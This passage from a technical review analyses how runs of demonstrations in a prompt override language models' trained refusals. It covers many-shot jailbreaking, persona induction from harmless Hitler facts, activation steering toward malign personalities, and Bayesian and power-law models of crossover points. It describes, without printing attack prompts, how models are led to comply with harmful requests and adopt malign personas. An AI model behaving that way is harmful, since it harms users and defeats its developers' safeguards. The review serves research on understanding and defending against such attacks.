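The cap exists because signals in the simple model have limited strength and everyone copies once a cascade has begun. Without either assumption, a rational reader can cross over, though usually much later than a naive one. In Ban and Koren's unbounded case, a rational reader needs 500 examples to cross over. A naive reader of the same examples would cross over at the seventh, because a single choice has a likelihood ratio of 3.

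Other kinds of unbounded signals give different rates, but *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (2017) proves that the log-odds always grow less than proportionally with the number of choices. Growth can be close to proportional for some signals, but it is extremely slow for signals that follow a bell curve. *Privacy-Aware Sequential Learning* (2025) puts the rate in its standard setting at the square root of the logarithm of the number of choices. At that rate, doubling the log-odds means raising the number of examples to the fourth power, for instance from 10 to 10,000.

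The cap also disappears if some people choose without seeing anyone else's choice, as in a model by Bohren that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe. Even a very long run then continues to provide evidence. If a reader knew that one in ten of the demonstrated assistants had answered independently, and signals were 70% accurate, she would cross over at the 139th example. A crossover after a hundred examples is therefore compatible with rational herding, provided that each example carries less weight as the run grows.

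### Order, contrary examples and mixed runs

A naive reader reaches the same total whatever order the examples come in. In Eyster and Rabin's main model, the earliest signals count for too much only because later people copied the earlier ones. If someone wrote all the demonstrations in advance, no copying took place, so an early example has no more influence than a late one.

For a rational reader, the order of the examples can be decisive. Before adding the disposition, eight compliant examples and one refusal in Ban and Koren's unbounded case give odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of compliance if the refusal comes first. If it comes last, the odds are about 2 to 1 against, because an assistant that refuses after eight compliances must have had a strong reason. Naive counting at 0.85 per example gives 377 to 1 in favour in both orders.

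In *Extensive Imitation*, Eyster and Rabin explain that the last choice matters so much because the person who made it saw everything the next person sees and also had private information. Anyone without information of her own should therefore follow him. They also show that a long run of identical choices should count for little against new evidence. In their example, 20% of patients recover with a good drug and 10% with a bad one. Even after an initial doctor and 31 followers have kept using a drug, a rational doctor should drop it if her first six patients fail to recover.

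The simple cascade model allows a late refusal only if a few people are better informed than the rest, and that refusal may then end the cascade.

The models also differ on prompts that mix compliant and refusing examples. If the two kinds alternate for long enough in the unbounded case, the odds settle at about 2.4 to 1 in favour of whichever came last. A naive reader considers only the lead of one kind over the other, so 30 compliant examples and 20 refusals would overcome odds of 1,000 to 1. Eyster and Rabin note that in Banerjee's restaurant example, a rational diner finds 98 choices of A out of 100 no more convincing than four out of six. Arieli and colleagues also study a rule that sets the belief equal to the share of people who chose an option. Under this rule, eight out of ten and 80 out of 100 have the same effect, whereas a naive reader would find a lead of 60 more convincing than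 a lead of six.

If the disposition to refuse is strong, many of these differences would appear only in the log-odds, because a rational reader who starts at 1,000 to 1 against complying would refuse wherever the single refusal appeared in the prompt.

### The rival predictions

The crossover points in this table are for 70% signals, except in the unbounded column, which uses Ban and Koren's case.

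| | Rational cascade | Rational, unbounded signals | Naive counting | One author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer run, prior odds 1 to 1,000 | No effect after the second example; never crosses over | Each example adds less; crosses over at 500 | Each example adds 0.85; crosses over at 9 | No effect after the first example; never crosses over |
| Early and late examples in an unbroken run | Only the first two count | Early ones count more | All count equally | All together count as one |
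| One refusal after a compliant run | May end the cascade | Outweighs the whole run | Cancels one example | Little effect |
| Mixed run | The first lead of two decides, unless a later choice breaks the cascade | The latest example counts most | The overall lead decides | Never crosses over |
| Stronger disposition, prior odds 1 to 1,000,000 | Never crosses over | Crosses over at 500,000 | Crosses over at 17 | Never crosses over |

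A steady rise in the log-odds of compliance well beyond the first few examples would count against both the rational cascade and the single-author case. Attributing the same examples to many independent sources would further test the single-author case. A reader who had counted them as a single piece of evidence should now give them much more weight, so a lack of change would count against this explanation.

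The clearest evidence against rational herding with unbounded signals would be a weight per example that stays constant over a long run, or a refusal that has the same effect at the end of a run as at the beginning. Log-odds that level off before the crossover, or a large effect of example order, would be evidence against naive counting. Naive counting also predicts that the crossover point rises in proportion to the prior log-odds.

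Evidence for naive herding is harder to obtain, because it has the same equation as ordinary Bayesian learning from independent examples. Simple conformity can look similar, because the pressure to conform also grows with the size of the crowd.

A direct test of naive herding would compare a run of independent examples with an equally long run in which the later examples visibly copy the first few. A naive reader would respond equally to both, while a reader who accounted for the copying would give the second less weight.

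## Bayesian models of learning from examples

The simplest Bayesian account of in-context learning adds the weights of the examples to the prior log-odds. Researchers have derived formulas from this idea for how behaviour changes as examples accumulate, but they disagree about whether language models follow Bayes' rule.

### Inferring what produced the prompt

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts with a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", and ends on "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large OpenAI model, gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from examples.

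Their explanation begins with pretraining. A short biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that can work out what kind of document it is reading will predict the next word better. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that ties a document together its concept. A prompt with several examples also has a concept, and the model's prediction is an average over the possible ones:

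probability of a reply = sum over concepts of (probability of the reply under that concept × probability of the concept given the prompt)

As examples accumulate, nearly all of the probability shifts to one concept, and the model continues the text in line with that concept. For refusals, the concept would be the type of assistant in the conversation.

Prompts don't look like ordinary documents. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between two examples is slightly misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still finds the right concept if each example provides more information about it than a join can remove. Suppose an example favours the right concept over a rival by 1.5 in log-odds, and the join removes at most 1. Each example then adds at least 0.5, so the odds against the rival grow exponentially with the number of examples. When some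 concepts are too similar to separate this way, longer examples still reduce the error.

The proof assumes that pretraining documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produce a symbol at each step. It also assumes that the trained model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly, and that the prompt's concept had a nonzero prior probability. The theory does not cover post-training.

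To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC and trained networks on it, including transformers, the type used in nearly all current language models. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The order of the examples also affected the results, although an ideal Bayesian reader would ignore the order of independent examples. In some settings, the networks did better with no examples than with a few.

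### A law for a run of examples

Arora and colleagues derive a formula for how the probability of the demonstrated behaviour rises with the number of examples. In the simplest case, the text follows either the demonstrated behaviour or a rival behaviour, with prior probabilities ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. An example has probability P⁺ if the text follows the demonstrated behaviour and P⁻ if it follows the rival.

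After n independent examples, Bayes' rule makes the probability of the demonstrated behaviour proportional to ρ⁺(P⁺)ⁿ and that of the rival proportional to ρ⁻(P⁻)ⁿ. Dividing each by their sum gives the updated probabilities. The chance of another such example is then P⁺ times the updated probability of the demonstrated behaviour, plus P⁻ times that of the rival:

chance of another such example = [ρ⁺(P⁺)ⁿ⁺¹ + ρ⁻(P⁻)ⁿ⁺¹] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)ⁿ + ρ⁻(P⁻)ⁿ]

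Real examples contain many tokens, and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply n by an efficiency K, which they estimate from the data. The log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour then come to

log-odds = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + n × K × log(P⁺/P⁻)

so the weight per example is K log(P⁺/P⁻), and it stays constant however long the run.

For instance, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.4 and K = 1, the weight per example is 0.69 and the crossover comes at the tenth example, as in the table at the start of this report. The chance of another such example rises from 0.40 with no examples to 0.60 after ten and 0.80 after twenty, where it levels off because it cannot exceed P⁺. With K = 0.5, the same rise takes twice as many examples.

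In the formula, post-training might lower ρ⁺, by making the unwanted behaviour less likely before the prompt includes any examples, or lower P⁺, by damaging the model's knowledge of what that behaviour looks like. If only ρ⁺ falls, enough examples bring the behaviour back at full strength.

Arora and colleagues tested this on small language models that they trained from scratch. Each training document came from one of five hidden Markov models, all equally common. The language models used the GPT-2 architecture, with 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million parameters. Those with at least three layers learned from examples in the prompt. The priors estimated with the formula should have been equal, because the five hidden Markov models were equally common, and they were noisy but roughly equal. Longer examples gave a higher K.

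They compared the law with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation. Each error below is the typical error in the predicted probability divided by the average probability.

| Curve | Fitted to all points | Predicted from the first 5% of points |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |
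| Bayesian law with more free parameters | 0.027 | 0.182 |

All the curves fit the complete data about equally well, but the Bayesian law was best at predicting a long run from its beginning. The four main curves ranked the same when the researchers trained every model for the same number of steps instead of with the same amount of computation.

However, having few parameters to estimate probably mattered at least as much to the successful version as its Bayesian derivation. The version in the last row of the table is also Bayesian, but it predicted worst of all. It allows a separate likelihood for every pair of hidden Markov models, while the successful version assumes that many of these likelihoods are equal.

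Arora and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on text from only one of the five hidden Markov models, to imitate training that favours one behaviour. Moderate fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, which shifted abruptly towards the favoured source once fine-tuning passed a threshold. The models retained what they had learned about the other four sources, so examples could still bring back those behaviours. Heavier fine-tuning damaged this learning too. The threshold rose with model size, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped restoring the other behaviours. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue at the scale of commercial systems.

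DPO had a less tidy effect, changing the learned distributions of all five sources and even lowering the probabilities for the favoured one. This is a known side effect, since DPO trains only the gap between the preferred and the rejected text, which can widen while both become less likely. The more DPO the researchers applied, the worse every curve fitted. Describing post-training in general as a change of prior is therefore too simple, even though the lower fitted prior in post-trained Llama suggests such a change.

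### When each further example counts for less

In the law above, the hundredth example has the same weight as the first. Bigelow and colleagues drop this assumption because earlier studies had found that the benefit of further examples declines roughly as a power of their number. If the nth example has a weight of A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1, the total weight of N examples is approximately A/(1-α) × N^(1-α). Writing γ for A/(1-α) and b for the prior log-odds gives

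log-odds = b + γN^(1-α)

When α = 0, every example counts equally. A higher α makes the weights decline faster. Bigelow and colleagues add this discount, which isn't part of Bayes' rule, to match how models behave.

The crossover point N* is where the log-odds reach zero, so γN^(1-α) must equal -b. Dividing by γ and raising both sides to the power 1/(1-α) gives

N* = (-b/γ)^(1/(1-α))

Suppose that γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the total evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. The first example then adds 1 to the log-odds, the tenth adds 0.16 and the forty-eighth adds 0.07. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 (b = -6.9) give a crossover at about 48 examples, and odds of 1 to 1,000,000 at about 191. Doubling γ cuts each number to a quarter, to about 12 and 48. These parameters are illustrative, not measured.

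The result depends heavily on α, as the table shows for γ = 1.

| α | Crossover, prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Crossover, prior odds 1 to 1,000,000 | Effect of doubling γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 14 | halves the crossover |
| 0.25 | 13 | 33 | cuts it to 40% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 191 | cuts it to a quarter |
| 0.75 | 2,300 | 36,400 | cuts it to a sixteenth |

Strengthening a disposition therefore helps more than the simple sum suggests. With α = 0.5, doubling the prior log-odds b quadruples the number of examples needed, N*, instead of doubling it. But changing the weight per example γ by the same factor has just as large an effect, because N* depends only on the ratio b/γ.

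The discount also helps test the herding models. Naive counting corresponds to α = 0, so a clearly positive α would be evidence against it. But a positive α would not establish rational herding, because the weight could equally decline if a reader suspects that the examples share a source, or if a network uses long prompts imperfectly.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula together with activation steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour without changing its prompt or its weights. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for answers that fit a certain personality and subtracted the average for answers that don't. Adding a multiple m of the difference to the activations in one layer pushes the model towards that personality, and subtracting it pushes the model away. They predicted that steering would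 add a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the number of examples:

log-odds = b + γN^(1-α) + am

where a is the effect of one unit of steering. In other words, steering acts like a change of prior. With the illustrative values above, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would move the crossover from 48 examples to 24, and steering that subtracts 2 would move it to 79.

The experiments used five personalities that post-training suppresses: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each, a model read up to 128 demonstrations and then said whether it would make a given statement. The answer that fit the personality was "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, so the model couldn't succeed by learning to agree with everything. The researchers combined 25 run lengths with 33 steering strengths and averaged each combination over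 100 random sequences.

They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. For the crossover points, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 respectively. The correlation was also 0.98 in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, though it adopted the personalities after only a few examples. The fit was looser for traits the models already tended to claim, such as an interest in science (0.87).

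These numbers are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. It left out one steering strength but fitted the formula to the full range of run lengths at the others, so it tested interpolation rather than the ability to predict a long run from a short one. A high correlation is also easier to get when the data follow a smooth curve from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The shift under steering is stronger evidence, because it didn't have to take the same form at every run length.

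When steering was too strong, it no longer had the predicted effect, and the answers drifted towards an even split between "yes" and "no", even after long runs of examples. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. A fixed shift in log-odds therefore describes steering well only over a limited range of strengths, and only in some models.

### Can training put a behaviour out of reach?

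In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, some long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has left with a non-zero probability. They score every sentence from -1 to +1 for a behaviour such as politeness, and split the model's probability distribution into a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. The ill-behaved part makes up a share w of the distribution before any prompt.

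The theorem requires that w is above zero and that the ill-behaved part has an average score of g or lower after every prompt, where g is negative. The two parts must also remain distinguishable. In text from the ill-behaved part, each further sentence must favour that part by more than some amount d in log-odds, on average, however long the text already is. Then for any small ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below g + ε. Its length in sentences is

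(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

This is close to the earlier arithmetic, because log(1/w) nearly equals the prior log-odds against the behaviour and d is a minimum weight per sentence. With d = 1 and ε = 0.1, the length is 11 sentences for a share of one in 1,000 and 18 for a share of one in 1,000,000.

The same reasoning applies to some common safeguards. If a developer has the model write n replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the required length increases by only log(n)/d. Fixed instructions at the start of the prompt help more, because the required length grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also count as evidence for its well-behaved part, so a user needs more text in total than in a single prompt.

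The theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that a run of ordinary demonstrations would work. Its most important assumption is that further text keeps adding evidence. Wolf and colleagues can relax this to let the evidence added decline as a power of the text's length, much like the discount in the belief model. But the assumption fails for a rational reader in the simple cascade model, who stops learning after two matching choices. Because the theorem assumes that language models have no such limit, it can't settle whether they do.

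Training usually leaves some probability of unwanted behaviour. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, explains why for a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies but penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. At the optimum, the probability of each reply is its earlier probability multiplied by exp(reward / penalty strength), rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. If refusing earns one point more than complying and the penalty strength is 0.1, training divides the odds of compliance by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This subtracts 10 from the log-odds, a large but finite change to the prior. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

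Still, the theorem applies only if the model has a distinct ill-behaved part that text can bring out, and a non-zero probability of harmful replies does not establish that. Angell and colleagues found harmful replies to many requests by sampling thousands of times, but some of those replies could be accidents that no particular context would make more likely.

Wolf and colleagues also suggest that training with human feedback may make the badly behaved part of a model easier to bring out. They estimated d by comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned to behave badly, and their estimate was about five times higher for a version of Llama 2 trained with human feedback than for the base model. If they are right, such training lowers the prior but raises the weight of each sentence, and the two effects partly cancel. They present this as a conjecture, and the fine-tuned copy is only a rough substitute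 for a part of the original model.

### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

In theory, pretraining should produce something close to Bayesian behaviour, because it rewards accurate prediction, and when documents come from many hidden sources, no method predicts better on average than Bayes' rule with the right prior. According to Fan's summary, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, divide a model's prediction error into the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal Bayesian predictor and the model's distance from that predictor. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the distance shrinks to zero. But this applies to prompts that resemble the training data, and a conversation in which an assistant complies with dozens of harmful requests is unlike that data.

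Arora and colleagues fitted their four main curves to seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors ranged only from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, with the Bayesian law at 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

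A sharper test checks for the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner must have. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin and gives heads a 70% chance. It then generates the next 49 flips itself and predicts the one after that. Any one generated sequence may raise or lower the prediction, but the average over many sequences should still be 70%, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin. The property follows from exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations makes no difference.

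Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Most models passed with 50 observed flips and 25 invented ones, but GPT-4 often failed. Failures were much more common with 100 invented flips. Most models also failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on made-up patient records. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty about the coin shrank more slowly with further data than it would for a Bayesian learner. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

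That conclusion is convincing for exact Bayesian inference, but the test is demanding because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate over a long sequence that the model generates itself. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Errors don't accumulate this way over a run of demonstrations, because someone else supplies the examples and the model makes only the last prediction.

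Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a different pattern on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times while it could see its earlier answers. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then stabilised. Starting the model with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning could also reduce it. The violation may therefore be largely temporary in this setting, although the martingale property requires more than a stable average. The violation appeared in the early steps here but mainly in the later steps in the coin experiments. The two tasks and prompts are probably too different for a direct comparison.

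*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) used biased coins to study how models weigh a prior against examples. At first, all the models assigned too high a probability to heads. Telling a base model the coin's true bias hardly helped, and it still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Showing it flips worked much better. Three flips made a clear difference, though even 100 did not bring the predictions fully into line with the coin's bias.

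Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin's chance of heads from 75% to 25% halfway through a run of 100 flips. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that counts all flips equally did not match the models' predictions. A calculation that discounts older flips matched them much better, and almost perfectly in some cases. It multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a fixed factor at each new flip. This factor was 0.88 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for the post-trained version, so a flip ten places back counts 28% as much as the latest one in the base model and less than 0.1% as much in the post-trained model. The factor also fell after post-training in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.49 to 0.31, but rose in Mistral-7B, from 0.69 to 0.91.

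This discount differs from the one in the belief model, where the total grows more slowly as the run gets longer but the formula doesn't weight examples by their position. In the coin calculation, recent flips count most, and the prior fades along with the oldest flips. If trained refusals faded in the same way, a strong disposition to refuse would offer little protection against a run of examples, and a few refusals at the end of the run would restore it. But a trained refusal may be nothing like a vague expectation about coins. Discounting old flips is also sensible when the coin has changed, so this result alone doesn't show that the models depart from Bayesian reasoning.

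Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models aren't exactly Bayesian and measure how much worse they predict than an ideal Bayesian predictor. They measure prediction loss in bits, and even an ideal predictor has a loss of one bit on a fair coin flip. After 256 examples of a two-way choice, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was only 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. For a four-way choice, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian predictor's than to the observed frequencies, especially after few examples. The order of the examples did affect the predictions, and the researchers traced this to how the models encode each token's position.

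These losses are small, but they are averages, so a model can still be badly wrong about the probability of rare behaviour. Suppose an ideal reader gives compliance a probability of one in 1,000 and a model gives it one in 100,000. The model's odds are too low by a factor of a hundred, yet this adds only about 0.005 bits to the average loss per prediction. At a weight of 0.69 per demonstration, the same error would move the crossover by almost seven examples.

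## Experiments on the number of examples and the strength of the disposition

During 2023, the longest prompt a language model could process grew from the length of a long essay to that of several novels, so researchers could test hundreds of demonstrations in one prompt. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) ran most of the tests in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* on Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model. The results are a poor guide to today's systems, but later studies still compare their data with the paper's fitted curve.

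The tests covered three kinds of behaviour: helping with harmful requests, answering yes-or-no questions as someone with a malign personality would, and replying to ordinary questions with insults. On Claude 2.0, five demonstrations had no effect on tasks where 256 consistently produced the behaviour. The compliance rate on harmful requests was still rising at the longest prompt length, nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models compared, including GPT-4 and the small Mistral 7B, answer as the malign personality would.

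### The power law

Anil and colleagues also recorded the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of fixed harmful replies, averaged over many requests. After n demonstrations it followed the curve

average NLL = C × n^(-α) + K

If K is zero, this is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. C, the intercept, sets the height of the line at one demonstration, and the exponent α sets how steeply it falls. (This α is not the discount in the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues.)

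The yes-or-no questions are the easiest case for working out a crossover point. The demonstrated answer becomes the more likely one when its NLL drops below 0.69, the value for a probability of one half. With K at zero, that happens at

N* = (C / 0.69)^(1/α)

The table gives approximate results for two illustrative intercepts, which correspond to probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in 1,000,000 after a single demonstration.

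| Exponent α | Crossover with C = 6.9 | Crossover with C = 13.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Doubling the intercept multiplies the number of examples needed to reach the crossover by 2, 4 or 16, depending on the exponent. Halving the exponent squares that number. Training that raises only the intercept therefore delays the crossover, perhaps beyond the longest prompt the model accepts, but doesn't rule it out.

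A large enough K would rule it out. The NLL can't fall below K, so the probability of the demonstrated answer can't exceed e^(-K). The rational reader in the simple cascade model, who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and never has more than a 0.30% chance of complying, would have a K of about 5.8.

K is harder to interpret for longer replies, because even a model that always complied could word its reply in many ways, and any particular wording would remain very improbable. In the training experiments with insults, the fixed replies had NLLs of roughly 100 to 160, or probabilities below one in 10⁴³. Such figures can show how quickly a reply becomes more likely, but not when the model would start to comply.

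### What training and size change

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during Anthropic's ordinary supervised and reinforcement training. The intercept rose, so harmful replies became less likely at the start of the curve, but the exponent did not fall and K did not change significantly. Further demonstrations still raised the probability of a harmful reply, and even training aimed at long runs of examples gave much the same result.

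The intercept can rise without the disposition getting stronger, because reinforcement learning can change how widely a model spreads its probability over different wordings, and this alone could make a fixed reply less likely. Anil and colleagues ran checks that ruled this out as the main cause of the rise.

Anil and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. On many tasks, the larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability. In the table's first case, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the crossover from 100 examples to 46. Larger models are generally better at learning from examples, so the researchers worried that these models would also be easier to override.

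The NLL also followed power laws on six harmless question-answering tasks. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the override uses the same machinery as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to remove the override without damaging that learning. They also found two different mechanisms that produced power laws in a simplified model of induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

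A shared curve is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, however, because different formulas can fit the same data. In the comparison by Arora and colleagues described earlier, four different curves fitted seven post-trained models about equally well. The data came from two reasoning tests, three personality tests and a set of harmful requests, with 50 long prompts per model and dataset. For any one model, the best and worst curves differed in error by at most 0.034, while the Bayesian law's error ranged from 0.069 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.290 for Gemma 2B. Model size did not simply explain these differences, since the 405-billion-parameter Llama had an error of 0.089, higher than the 8B model's.

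Arora and colleagues found that post-training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's prior for harmful compliance and for all three malign personalities. With enough examples, though, the posterior (the updated probability that the text follows the demonstrated behaviour) levelled off near its maximum in both the base and the tuned version. They conclude that post-training lowers the prior probability of unsafe behaviour without removing what the model has learned about it.

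Part of this result follows from the formula itself. In the Bayesian law, the posterior always approaches 1 if the examples favour the demonstrated behaviour at all, so the law cannot represent a permanent cap. The data also show that the rise happened within prompts short enough to fit in the model's context window. Tuning may have done more than lower the prior, since the tuned version generally learned better from examples than the base version, but not on the harmful requests.

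### When a few examples are enough

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Berczi, Kim and colleagues describe a much faster shift in Llama 3.3 70B. Their prompts contained questions about Adolf Hitler's life, with answers such as "I was born in Austria near the German border". Each fact was harmless and did not identify him by itself. The researchers then asked the model five questions about its identity and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20 times each.

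With about six facts, half of the answers to identity questions matched Hitler, and with 15 nearly all did. Another model rated the answers to unrelated questions for alignment on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average fell from about 92 to 53. The average fell less on a broader set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74, because the persona has little effect on the answers to many of them.

Six facts are surprisingly few to make a model call itself Hitler when it otherwise almost never does. They are probably enough because each is strong evidence about who is speaking. Suppose the prior odds that the speaker is Hitler are 1 to 1,000,000, and each fact is ten times as probable if the speaker is Hitler as otherwise. Six facts then bring the odds to even. If a behaviour with the same prior odds needed 128 examples to reach even odds, each example would be only about 1.11 times as probable under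 that behaviour as otherwise. A harmful request with a helpful reply may well be closer to the second case, since it could appear in many kinds of text.

Susceptibility depended on both the model and the persona. Of three open models, Llama shifted fastest and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most resistant. With 32 facts about Hitler, Llama's alignment score fell to 20 to 30, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still scored 70 to 80.

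The order reversed for the Terminator, a film character who is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. In prompts set in 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44% of the time after a single fact, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 facts. Examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no shift, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must point to a coherent character that the model knows well from pretraining.

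They also varied the strength of a trained disposition directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts for five passes through the data, then gave it examples in which an ordinary AI assistant answered similar questions. Here the fine-tuning instilled the persona, and the examples worked against it.

| Passes of fine-tuning | Identity answers matching Hitler, before the examples | Log-odds | Share of lost alignment that the examples restored |
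|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 0.9 | 68% |
| 5 | 99% | 4.6 | 14% |

A stronger disposition clearly resisted the examples better. If examples have a constant weight, the crossover should come about five times as late after five passes as after two. Berczi and colleagues interpret the result as showing that examples can no longer shift the disposition, but longer runs would be needed to rule out a late crossover.

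In the copies with one or two passes of training, the first four to eight examples made the Hitler persona more common, although their content should have made it less common. Simple addition doesn't explain this. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format itself resembled the fine-tuning data and triggered the persona before the content could counteract it.

### Tests on current models

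The newest commercial models differ widely too. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight demonstrations of an assistant offering reckless advice about money or extreme sports. They then asked 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects, and had another model judge the answers. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, 31% were misaligned after the financial advice and 32% after the sports advice. Without demonstrations, none were. Leaving out every question connected to money, risk, health or crime barely changed the rates.

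Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, of about 11 percentage points for financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. A set of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 demonstrations, and most refused or became incoherent.

On Gemini, the financial examples had the strongest effect in runs of two to eight, and the effect faded in longer runs as refusals became more common. Evidence that simply added up could not produce this decline. The rise and fall resembles the behaviour of the suspicious reader described earlier, who takes too much agreement as a sign that the examples have a common source. Longer runs could equally make the harmful pattern easier to detect, and so more likely to trigger a trained refusal.

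In other tests, compliance kept rising with the number of harmful demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports this in all seven models it covers, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5.

### Why the thresholds differ so much

| Study | Model | Demonstrated behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berczi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Hitler persona | Crossover at about 6 |
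| Berczi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | German cities, dishes, bird names | No shift by 90 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reckless financial advice | Strongest at 2 to 8, but below half of answers |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reckless advice | No effect |
| Anil and colleagues | Five models from 2023 or earlier | Malign personality | About 128 enough |
| Anil and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | Harmful replies | None at 5, consistent at 256 |

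Some of the variation comes from the prior, which depends on the requests researchers choose. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept only 50 clearly harmful requests, which the models they checked had refused when given no examples. This selects for strong dispositions, so the thresholds should be higher than for a set that includes borderline requests.

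By contrast, Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that they expected models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, because they wanted to observe the whole curve, from a slow start through a sudden rise to a plateau. Their formula predicts crossover points very well, but mostly for behaviours that do cross over, and it may do worse on dispositions that the examples don't override.

The weight per example also varies, even within one task. When Liu and colleagues tried ten sets of eight financial examples on Gemini, the effect ranged from 11 to 41 percentage points. A threshold measured with only one set of examples could therefore be far from the average.

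Training also matters and can outweigh size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and ranked GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B among the three safest. It attributes their safety to reasoning about a request before answering. In Dai and Patel's tests, even 128 harmful demonstrations barely changed GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour. The link between size and susceptibility in the Claude 2.0 family comes from models with similar training, so it may not hold across families.

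The choice of measure can matter as much as any of these. In the tests by Kim, Lee and colleagues, the NLL of harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B fell steadily as demonstrations were added, yet its compliance rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. In the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the same model adopted malign personalities within 128 examples, but it only had to answer yes or no. Depending on which result they saw, a reader might conclude that examples have little effect on Llama 3.1 8B or that they change its behaviour easily.

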